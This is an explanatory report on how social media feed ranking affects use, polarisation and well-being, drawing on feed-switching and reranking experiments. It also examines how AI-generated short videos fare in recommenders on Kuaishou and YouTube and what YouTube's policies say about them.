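The same students who wanted $55 to quit TikTok on their own would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. Students who did not use TikTok would have paid more. Among people who used a platform they would like to see gone, 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

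Students in this position may not lack self-control, since using the app can be sensible while their friends are on it. But the hours they spend on it are weak evidence of whether it makes them better off. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two platforms in the experiment benefit students by the usual measure of consumer surplus, but harm them once the effect on non-users is included.

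The result for Instagram is much weaker than for TikTok. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having it on campus, and the average payment was $6. The TikTok answers are also inconsistent. Judging by their answers about money, 60% of TikTok users would have been better off without it on campus for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. The sample included only students, who may feel more pressure than older adults to use the same platforms as their friends.

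### The case for engagement data

A major practical advantage of engagement data is its volume. X users write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. A recommender system has to evaluate millions of posts that no one has reviewed, and almost every viewing produces a click or a pause. Surveys produce several orders of magnitude less data, according to Kleinberg and colleagues.

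People may also describe their tastes too favourably in surveys. Someone may tell a researcher that they want documentaries and then watch pranks all evening. Milli and colleagues note that economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements, partly because people may say what they think the questioner wants to hear. Even honest answers can produce a feed with problems, as Milli and colleagues' simulated feed did by favouring the reader's side.

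Defenders also point out that ranking by engagement keeps people coming back. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that in platforms' experiments, users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently return more over the long run than users with chronological ones. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, the researcher Jonathan Stray agrees and adds that such ranking is not universally bad for users. The argument is a good one under Kleinberg's model, where the impulsive self can prolong a visit but only the reflective self can decide to start one. It is weakened by the fact that habit and fear of missing out also bring people back, as the experiments by Allcott and Bursztyn suggest.

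Critics mostly want to supplement engagement data with other evidence, not discard the data. Even a small survey can help. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether people report more satisfaction after longer sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down, and the platform could help people stop sooner.

A platform can also train a model to predict how people it never surveyed would answer. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests. Judged by those answers, the company's older rules were right 48.3% of the time when they labelled a video as a match, and the new model was right 63.2% of the time. In a test with over 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking raised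 the number of high ratings by 5.4%, cut low ratings by 6.84% and raised total engagement by 5.2%.

This shows that surveys can work at scale and that better matches need not reduce engagement. It does not show what a company would do if better matches did reduce engagement. Meta also asks its question in the middle of a feed, when people may answer on impulse, and a video can match someone's interests even when they would rather be asleep.

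Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms leave a group of users out of each design change for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let independent auditors check them. These tests would show when a change increases viewing for a month but drives people away within a year, though a change that keeps people using the platform out of habit would still look like a success.

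Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-ranked feed and a chronological feed with one that gave less space to toxic posts and extremely frequent posters. The redesigned feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before.

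## Experiments that changed people's feeds

The audit by Milli and colleagues recorded people's reactions to individual posts. To learn how a different ranking affects people over time, researchers have to change people's real feeds for weeks or months, as several teams have done since 2020. Most of them worked during American election campaigns and asked about politics, because many people feared that ranking by engagement was making the two parties hate each other. The teams also recorded how long people spent on the platforms, what they saw and, on X, whom they followed.

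### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The first large test was a joint project between Meta and outside academics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave one randomly chosen group of volunteers a chronological feed and left another group with the usual ranked one. The trial ran for three months around the 2020 US presidential election, with more than 20,000 participants each on Facebook and Instagram.

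People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there. On both, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and slurs, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But the researchers found no significant difference in how far apart people were on the issues, how much they disliked the other party or how much they knew about politics.

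Meta has cited the result as evidence that its platforms influence politics less than many people assume. The outside academics had the final say over the analysis plan and the text, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, another paper from the project. But Meta collected much of the data and wrote the code that processed the raw records. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission".

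### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

While the trial was running, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking, which it called "break-glass" measures, to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures, which altered the ranked feed used as the comparison. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

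The size of that fall matters because Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. For every 100 untrustworthy items in a chronological feed, a ranked feed of the same length had about 59. If Meta's measures cut the ranked figure by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, the measures did not cover the whole trial, and a surge in false election claims may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

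*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes what outsiders know about the 63 measures. Jackson helped write a leaked congressional memo that explains 12 of them. One reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the probability, estimated by software, that it broke Facebook's rules, so a post rated 30% likely to be hate speech lost 30% of its reach. Facebook withdrew a measure against voter-fraud claims on 30 November and several others in December, then temporarily restored them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The trial ended on 23 December, so some of the documented measures were in force for only part of it. The dates of most of the other 51 are not public.

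Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stand by their methods and results, and say they described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggests. They had also acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That is a reasonable defence of the paper, but the caveat limits what anyone can conclude about Facebook in normal times, because the trial compared a chronological feed with Facebook's feed as it was that autumn. If the usual algorithm does more harm than the emergency version, the trial could not have detected the extra harm.

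### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta trial also only took the algorithm away from people who already had it, and their opinions may have formed under its influence long before. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both adding and removing the algorithm in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers did not need the company's help. They paid 4,965 active American users to keep to one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks.

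At the start, 76% of participants were using the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers compared people who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

| | Switched to the ranked feed | Switched to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
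| Prioritised issues such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are larger than chance would normally produce, and none in the second column are. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the true effect on opinions about the Trump investigations could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. Across all the questions about policy and current events combined, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift, while Democrats' views hardly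 changed.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other. These findings match those from Facebook and Instagram.

The difference between switching on and switching off probably comes from the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each version of the feed for several hundred participants. The ranked feed had slightly more conservative posts, and more from political activists of both sides. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the ranked one. A recommendation can then outlast the algorithm that made it:

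1. Someone turns on the ranked feed and sees a post by an activist they have never heard of.
2. They like it and follow the activist.
3. They go back to the chronological feed, which now includes the activist's posts.

Gauthier and colleagues checked this by looking at participants' chronological feeds after the seven weeks, including those of people who were using the ranked feed. Conservative accounts produced about 24% of the posts in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm, compared with about 15% for people who had never switched. This difference did not exist before the experiment. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed.

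This may reconcile the two trials. Facebook and Instagram users who lost their ranked feeds presumably still followed the pages and accounts that ranking had led them to, so a null result after switching the algorithm off does not show whether it had affected them earlier. The platforms also differ. Facebook's feeds depend more on friends and family than X's do, and X's algorithm favoured one political side in 2023. Gauthier and colleagues call for tests of switching the algorithm on at other platforms.

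The explanation also depends on a fairly small group, the 556 people who started with a chronological feed and let the researchers see whom they followed. People who had chosen that feed were older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but people who like to control their own feed may react differently to an algorithm in ways the survey did not measure.

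### Feeds that demote hostile posts

Chronological order is only one alternative to engagement ranking. With a browser extension, researchers can also reorder a feed by their own rules after the platform sends it, without the company's cooperation.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for antidemocratic ideas, and the extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others. People who saw fewer of them felt warmer towards the opposing party, and people who saw more felt colder. The shift was about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which The Decoder's *Study shows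 how feed ranking shapes political hostility* compares to three years of ordinary change in the United States.

So ranking can change how people feel about their opponents, even though switching a whole algorithm on or off did not. This is probably because Piccardi and colleagues changed the posts most likely to cause dislike, while a switch to chronological order changes the whole feed and may add some hostile posts while removing others. The ten-day experiment was too short to show whether the effect lasts.

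Northwestern University reported an experiment with a redesigned feed on Bluesky, a smaller network where outsiders can build feeds. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes how researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks. The redesigned feed gave less weight to politically extreme users. The researchers were mainly interested in what people believe about others. They argue that engagement ranking amplifies angry, moralising posts about opposing groups, so readers overestimate how much the two parties hate each other.

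### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking instead promotes posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. Suppose that 60% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans would like one post, and 25% of each party would like another. In a network with equal numbers of both, 32% of users would like the first post, so it would rank higher under ordinary engagement ranking. A simple bridging rule could score each post by its approval in the party that likes it less, which would put the second post ahead, 25% to 4%.

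Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this idea alongside others. They held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of desktop users. Of the 9,386 people analysed, 2,729 kept their normal feeds, and between 1,312 and 1,444 used each of the five rankers.

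| Ranker | What it did | Fall in affective polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | 0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took typically conservative positions, or the reverse | Not significant |
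| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on subjects the person cared about, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | 0.044 |

Across all five rankers, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by 1.5 points out of 100. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so the drop equals about two and a half years of growth. The researchers' combined index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile. Both figures describe the same small effect, which seems larger when compared with yearly growth only because that growth is also small.

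Trust in other people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for opponents or support for political violence. Even Add News did not make people better informed, though that was its main purpose.

The changes in use were also small. Compared with people who kept the normal feeds, people with altered feeds spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a feed can be better for society without necessarily making a platform lose its audience. The result for X supports this conclusion, but the results for Facebook and Reddit suggest a very small loss of use.

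People also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from two rankers, Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that bad news can upset people and that surprising political posts can be unpleasant. These two rankers also replaced posts from accounts people followed with posts from unfamiliar ones. The ranker that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones lowered polarisation by almost as much as Add News, without significantly worsening people's experience.

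The trial has some weaknesses. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, though those who left did not differ significantly from those who stayed. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded the two rankers that used its software to score posts. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because it would also reach phones and give politicians and journalists a reason to post differently, but they could not test this.

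### What happened when toxic posts disappeared

If hostile posts keep people on a site, a company loses money by removing them. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of hiding such posts in an experiment with 742 desktop users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. A classifier estimated what share of readers would call each post, comment or reply toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. For six weeks, a browser extension hid everything with an estimate above 30% from a randomly chosen group, without telling its members when the hiding began. This removed about 7% of what they would have seen.

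Those users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 9%. They also saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other sites, mostly other social media such as Reddit. A platform that cleans up its feed may therefore lose some of its audience to competitors that do not. Jason Burton and colleagues found benefits from alternative rankings in their own experiment. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*, they suggest that regulation may be necessary because platforms could resist changes that threaten their business.

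Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues then ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people to find out whether toxic posts attract attention because people like them. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much participants would want to be paid to read similar posts later. There was some evidence that they wanted more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one, but swearing made no significant difference. So a hateful post may draw clicks from people who would rather not have seen it.

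*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding toxic posts and comments worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression. The researchers hid this content on Facebook, X and Reddit from randomly chosen desktop users for six weeks, in one wave during the 2024 election campaign and another in 2025. Toxic items fell from about 8% of what people saw to almost none. Among the 664 people in the main analysis, symptoms worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points, from about 31%.

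The hiding process itself did not cause this, because another group lost a similar number of randomly chosen posts and its mental health did not change. The researchers think people lost contact with others along with the hostility. An angry post by a friend about a school closure, for example, also shows what the friend cares about. People in the filtered group felt lonelier, and the harm was greater among those whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances. It was close to zero among people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear side agreed with the reader's own party.

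More than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled are missing from the main analysis, though hiding toxic posts doesn't appear to have affected who dropped out. The researchers added the loneliness questions only after the first wave's six-week survey, so fewer people answered them. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in a larger group, but most of their rankers moved or replaced posts instead of only hiding them. Experiments in which people left Facebook found small improvements in well-being, which suggests that hiding toxic posts doesn't just have a weaker form of the effect of leaving. The researchers propose putting a warning on toxic posts and letting readers decide whether to open them.

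### What the trials can show about choice and attention

These changes to ranking barely affected how much time people spent on social media, except when the algorithm was removed entirely. The payments in Allcott and colleagues' study cut use by 56 minutes a day, while the re-ranked and filtered feeds changed time on a platform by less than two minutes. Ranking had a much larger effect on whose posts people spent that time on. In the recordings by Gauthier and colleagues, the median post had 933 likes in X's ranked feed and 40 in the chronological feed. This is partly because the algorithm shows some posts to many people, who then like them, but the chronological feed still gave far more space to posts that few people had seen.

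*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed for all users. Retweets fell by an average of 1.5 per user, although they rose in about a third of the simulations. The remaining retweets were spread more evenly across the accounts people already followed, and fewer went to accounts popular with similar users. This could help an illustrator with 300 followers, but not one with no followers. The simulated feed showed people only accounts they had retweeted before, so it can't be used to estimate how much newcomers would lose.

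These trials provide less evidence about what people would choose. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, but the heaviest users favour the algorithm by 44% to 38%. Only 24% of participants in the X experiment were using the chronological feed at the start. The participants were active users, who may like algorithms more than most people do, but many may also have kept the ranked feed because it was the default. Even a legal right to a feed without profiling may change little for someone who already follows the accounts an algorithm recommended.

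Each trial also changed the feeds of only a few people while everyone else kept posting as before. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this misses a second effect, in which people learn from ranking what kind of post spreads and gradually change what they write. Milli and colleagues made the same criticism of the Meta trial. The first toxicity experiment gives some direct evidence that what people read affects what they write. Users who saw fewer toxic posts wrote posts and comments that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

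Most participants in the browser-extension trials also saw their usual feeds on their phones. In the mental health study, participants did 61% of their Facebook browsing on a desktop computer, compared with perhaps 35 to 40% for Facebook users in general. The usual feeds on phones would have diluted the effects, but it is hard to know by how much, because people who install research software for money may react differently from others. The platforms were mostly text-based networks where people follow friends, public figures or topics. The only video site was YouTube, where the researchers hid written comments and replies. No trial changed the main feed of TikTok or a similar app, where following accounts matters much less.

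## Machine-made clips in short-video feeds

On short-video apps, most of the feed comes from strangers, so a machine-made clip can reach people who have never heard of its maker. In *Measured from the feed* (2026), Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues use their own counts and figures published by video-generating services to estimate that people will generate 6.2 to 9.5 billion AI videos in 2026. For comparison, people upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube every day, or over 7 billion a year, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026). Many people generate clips that they never post, so only some of the AI videos compete for viewers.

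### Matched pairs on a Chinese platform

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale over Preference*, studied what happened to AI clips on a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. They don't name the platform, but they cite Kuaishou's financial results for its spending on AI content, and four of the ten authors work at Kuaishou. The data come from the platform's Local Life channel, which promotes local businesses. In early 2024, the platform gave the channel's creators a tool for making videos with AI. From June 2024 to May 2025, about 35% of active creators used it, and AI clips made up about 30% of the channel's videos. The researchers counted clips with the label that the tool attaches as AI-generated and all others as human-made.

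Creators who adopt such a tool differ from those who don't. Before any matching, the adopters in the study had uploaded an average of 20 videos each in two weeks, while the others had uploaded 5. A plain comparison would credit the tool with a gap that already existed. The researchers therefore used matching, which pairs each adopter with a non-adopter who was as similar as possible beforehand:

1. They identified 10,763 creators who first used the tool in late March 2025 and posted at least one AI clip in April or May, and 376,713 active creators who never used it.
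2. For each adopter, they considered only non-adopters from the same city who made the same category of content for the same tier of brand.
3. From these, they chose the one with the most similar follower count and the most similar uploads, plays and watch time over the previous 14 and 60 days.

The researchers formed 2,497 pairs of creators. They also paired viewings in which similar people watched clips from similar creators at the same time of day, and then paired clips that similar creators uploaded on the same date.

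| What they paired | Pairs | AI compared with its human match |
|---|---|---|
| Creators who adopted the tool and creators who did not | 2,497 | Typically four more videos in two months, with similar total views |
| Viewings of AI clips and viewings of human-made clips | 47,288 | Valid views 7.6 percentage points less common, full views 2.7 points less common |
| AI clips and human-made clips | 178,854 | Typically 59 fewer showings in 31 days, and 90% of all showings reached two days sooner |

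A valid view lasts at least seven seconds, or to the end of a shorter clip. A full view lasts to the end of a clip of any length. The adopters got similar total views from more videos, so each video drew fewer on average. Shi and colleagues call this pattern "scale over preference" because volume made up for weaker demand.

The adopters posted fewer human-made clips than their matches did, according to a graph in the study's supplement, which gives no estimate of the size of the gap. Some AI clips therefore probably replaced human-made ones by the same people. The adopters' human-made clips still brought in a substantial part of their views, so the similar totals don't show that AI clips alone could have held the same audience.

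The viewing gap could partly reflect length, since AI clips averaged 21 seconds and human-made clips 41. The shorter length could explain why people spent slightly less time on each AI clip, but not why they finished AI clips less often, because shorter clips are easier to finish.

### An index of supply against preference

Shi and colleagues combine the two sides of this pattern in one number:

index = ln(S/P)

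S is the number of AI clips uploaded for each human-made clip. P is viewers' preference for AI clips relative to human-made ones, which the researchers measure by the share of showings that become valid views. Suppose creators upload 60 AI clips for every 100 human-made ones, so S is 0.60, and showings of AI clips become valid views 35% as often as showings of human-made clips, so P is 0.35. Then S/P is about 1.71, and the index, ln(S/P), is about 0.54. The index is zero when S and P are equal and rises as supply grows relative to preference.

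These are realistic values. During April and May 2025, S was mostly between 0.55 and 0.70 and P between 0.30 and 0.40. The index was above ln(1.5), or about 0.41, on most of the 61 days.

If P was also about 0.35 among the matched viewings, the gap of 7.6 percentage points in valid views means that people stayed for roughly 12% of human-made clips and 4% of AI clips, about a threefold difference.

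But the index is a poor measure of harm. If creators uploaded only 5 AI clips for every 100 human-made ones and viewers stayed for them 3% as often, the index would be 0.51, nearly the same as before, although hardly anyone would see an AI clip. If viewers liked both kinds equally and AI clips outnumbered human-made ones two to one, it would be 0.69, although viewers would have lost nothing. The loss to human creators depends on how many showings go to AI clips, which the recommender determines.

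### How the recommender responded

Shi and colleagues estimate, using a regression on matched pairs of clips, that the recommender showed an AI clip roughly a sixth as often as its human-made match. If that ratio held for every clip, and there were 60 AI clips for every 100 human-made ones (S = 0.60), AI clips would be about 38% of uploads but only 9% of showings. The 9% is a rough figure because the ratio describes typical clips, and a few hits can take a large share of all showings.

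New AI clips also got less exposure as more were uploaded. The researchers used a year of daily data to test for Granger causality, meaning whether past changes in one quantity help predict later changes in another. Increases in AI uploads predicted lower median exposure for new AI clips over the following days. Exposure did not predict uploads, and the researchers found no similar pattern for human-made clips. An extra 10,000 AI clips in a day was associated with a rise of about 1.4 percentage points in the share of new AI clips shown ten times or fewer.

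Preference (P) and supply (S) were each separately associated with exposure. In the researchers' model, if S rises from 0.55 to 0.70 and P stays the same, the median exposure of AI clips relative to human-made ones falls by about 0.14. If P falls by 0.05 and S stays the same, it falls by about 0.13.

The fall in exposure does not require a rule against AI, because engagement ranking demotes any clip that people swipe past. Part of the fall may also have come from more AI clips sharing the same number of test showings. Shi and colleagues suspect that AI clips depend more on these early showings than human-made clips do. Granger tests cannot separate the two explanations, and a third factor, such as a change in what businesses were advertising, could have moved both uploads and exposure.

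Because of the falling exposure, extra AI clips added few views. When creators as a group uploaded 10% more AI clips, total views of AI clips rose by only 1% to 2%, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no increase. When they uploaded 10% more human-made clips, total views of those clips rose by 5% to 7%. A creator can still gain views by posting more AI clips even though the group gains almost none, because some of those views come from other people's AI clips.

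As the supply of AI clips grew, the average rates of valid and full views across all new clips stayed about the same. Shi and colleagues conclude that the recommender shielded viewers from the increase. But they measured only how people reacted to the clips they were shown, so they would miss someone who got bored and opened the app less often.

The type of recommender also made a difference. Across 4,735 pairs of similar viewers, AI clips' share of exposure was about 2 percentage points lower for the person whose system was driven by everyone's feedback than for the one whose system was driven by their own.

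If the platform shows an AI clip of a dancing dumpling to 100 people and 95 swipe past it, a system that relies on everyone's feedback will show such clips less to all of them. One that relies on individual feedback can keep showing them to the five who watched. The first system's stronger damping therefore spares most viewers clips they would skip, but the few who enjoy them also see fewer. The researchers do not explain how the platform assigned people to the two systems, so the groups may have differed in ways that matching missed.

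### How far the Chinese result applies

Kuaishou has a commercial interest in the study's conclusion. It sells Kling, one of the largest video generators, and runs the recommender that, according to the study, keeps AI clips in check. University researchers led the work, and some of its findings are unflattering to AI video, but the analysis depends on the company's records.

The Local Life channel is also an unusual place to look for effects on art. A restaurant owner who posts an AI clip of a noodle dish mainly wants customers and may be glad to stop filming. If viewers skip the clip, the owner has lost an advertisement. The study includes no creators comparable to a professional animator, who would be hurt much more by losing half their audience to AI clips.

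The labels are another weakness because creators can make AI clips with outside tools that leave no label. The researchers checked a sample with a commercial detector, which flagged 69% of the clips the platform had labelled as AI, but also 24% of the 339 unlabelled clips treated as human-made. If the detector catches 69% of all AI clips and never flags human ones, about 35% of the supposedly human clips were AI-generated. If it wrongly flags one human clip in ten, the share is about 24%. The share would be near zero only if nearly all the flags were mistakes.

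This contamination could bias the comparison in either direction. If the hidden AI clips were as unpopular as the labelled ones, viewers preferred human work more strongly than the study found. If outside tools made better clips than the platform's tool, the study overstated how popular human-made clips were. The results also describe clips from one company's tool in 2025, and video generators have improved since.

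Matching also removed most of the adopters, since only 2,497 of 10,763 (23%) had a close enough match. Those who remained were small creators with about 15 followers on average. They had uploaded about 7 videos each in the two weeks before the study period, compared with 20 for adopters as a whole, so the study probably left out the people most likely to flood a feed. The finding that adopters got similar total views is also fragile. The regression estimates range from about 9% more valid views to about 14% fewer full views, and a fairly weak unmeasured difference between the groups could explain either.

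The study infers preference from watching, which is an imperfect guide to what people want. The most important gap for human creators is that Shi and colleagues included the supply of AI clips in their model of how many views human creators get, but published only the effect of human supply. The study therefore shows that the recommender held AI clips back, but not whether human creators lost views to them.

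### Kapwing's counts on YouTube

Far less is public about YouTube, where outsiders mostly have to count the clips they see. The most widely cited figures come from Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, which uses data from October 2025. Kapwing sells video-editing software, and The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* notes that this gives it a commercial interest in human-made content. Kapwing also benefits from the publicity.

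Kapwing's staff opened a new YouTube account and scrolled through the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. Of these, 104 (21%) were AI-generated, though none of the first 16 was. The staff classed 165 (33%) as "brainrot", meaning compulsive nonsense, often made with AI.

One account at one moment is a small sample, and the staff's behaviour may have affected the result. If someone lingered on a strange clip to decide whether it was AI, YouTube's system could have treated that as interest and shown more clips like it. Kapwing did not report how long its staff watched each clip. It also acknowledged that only Google knows whether the result came from the algorithm or from the number of uploads.

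A new account has no viewing history, so a recommender has to rely on what other people watched, much like a popularity chart. Regular users may therefore see fewer AI clips than a new account does, or more if they have watched a lot of them.

For its second count, Kapwing went through the top 100 trending channels in every country by hand and picked out the ones it considered AI slop. It took their views, subscribers and estimated income from Social Blade, a site that tracks channel statistics. According to Search Engine Journal, Kapwing found that 278 of the 15,000 channels posted only AI slop. Together, those 278 had 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and an estimated $117 million a year in advertising revenue.

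Those totals are small compared with YouTube as a whole. Shorts get an average of 200 billion views a day, according to YouTube's *From the CEO* (2026), the annual letter from its chief executive, Neal Mohan. The channels' 63 billion lifetime views therefore equal less than eight hours of Shorts viewing. According to the letter, YouTube also paid creators, artists and media companies over $100 billion in four years, so $117 million is about 0.5% of an average year's payments. The revenue figure is a guess, since Social Blade multiplies views by a typical rate and cannot tell whether a channel earns anything.

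Kapwing's two counts are hard to reconcile. If AI clips got 21% of all Shorts views, they would get about 42 billion a day, and the 278 channels' lifetime total would equal a day and a half of those views. Either most AI views go to channels that Kapwing did not count, or new accounts see far more AI clips than other people do, or both. Kapwing may have missed many AI views because it looked only at trending channels and excluded any that mixed AI with human work.

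Some of the largest channels do not fit the Chinese pattern either. Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel on which cute pets defeat wild animals, had 2.02 billion views from 140 videos, or about 14 million each. Other channels rely on volume. Search Engine Journal describes 26 channels that posted about 900 fake news videos during the trial of the musician Sean Combs and collected nearly 70 million views, or fewer than 80,000 per video. Kapwing's list includes only successful channels, so it cannot show how many AI channels get few views.

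### YouTube's response

In a section of his January 2026 letter headed "Managing AI slop", Mohan promises to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content by building on YouTube's systems for fighting spam and clickbait. In the same letter, he celebrates the more than one million channels a day that used YouTube's AI tools in December. Google had also built its Veo 3 video generator into Shorts. Li and Banks argue that platforms are paying for slop through their revenue programmes and AI tools while promising to limit it.

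YouTube removed some of the biggest AI slop channels that month. According to Net Influencer's *YouTube removes major AI slop channels*, Kapwing found that 16 of the 100 most-subscribed had been deleted (11) or stripped of their videos (5). They had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, about 7.5% of the total for the 278 channels. Tubefilter (2026) put the number at 18 or more and noted that AI slop was still prevalent on YouTube.

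YouTube's rules focus on mass production rather than AI, and mostly affect income. Under a policy that YouTube renamed "inauthentic content" in July 2025, a channel cannot earn money from videos that look made from a template "with little to no variation". Reviewers apply the rule to whole channels because they cannot check every video. Creators who use AI can still earn money if they add their own ideas.

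In July 2026, YouTube renamed the policy again and described three kinds of content that cannot earn money:

- **Generic or repetitive videos**, such as characters who meet the same fate in the same situation over and over.
- **"Unsatisfying or off-putting" videos**, such as a long series about animals in exaggerated distress.
- **AI personas posing as human experts** on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics.

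A spokesperson told Tubefilter that the rules themselves had not changed. Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, called the unwanted material "content farming" in TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content*. Halprin also described viewers who found manipulative videos so unpleasant that they might not return to the channel, or even to YouTube.

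Cutting off payments should discourage people who make clips only for advertising money. It does not stop the recommender from showing existing clips, or affect people who earn in other ways. The page for Three Minutes Wisdom, for example, appears to link to a shop that pays for referrals.

YouTube has also tested a survey that asks viewers to rate how much a video seems like AI slop on a five-point scale, according to Constantin (2026) in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. This could catch clips that hold people's attention but leave them dissatisfied, which the Chinese recommender's valid views would miss. The survey's accuracy depends on how well viewers can recognise AI, and Constantin reports concern that Google could use their answers to train its own video models.

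YouTube does not let viewers block AI content, as Oisin reported in November (*YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It*, 2026), though some other platforms offer controls. In August, creators worried that a planned change to how YouTube counts views would bring in more slop, according to Mendez (*YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop*, 2026).

### Measurements since the removals

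Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI clips remained common on YouTube, but no one has published a repeat of the 500-video test to show whether their share has changed. Lajka's New York Times article, *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. The reporters opened a private browser, watched a video from a popular children's channel and then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes. They judged each clip by eye, looked for YouTube's label and used an AI detector.

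In one session, more than 40% of the clips shown after a CoComelon video of "Wheels on the Bus" appeared to contain AI visuals. A single session following a nursery rhyme does not show what most people see. The reporters sent YouTube five channels as examples, and YouTube stopped all five from earning advertising revenue. YouTube does not require labels on animated AI videos for children, so parents have little to help them identify these videos.

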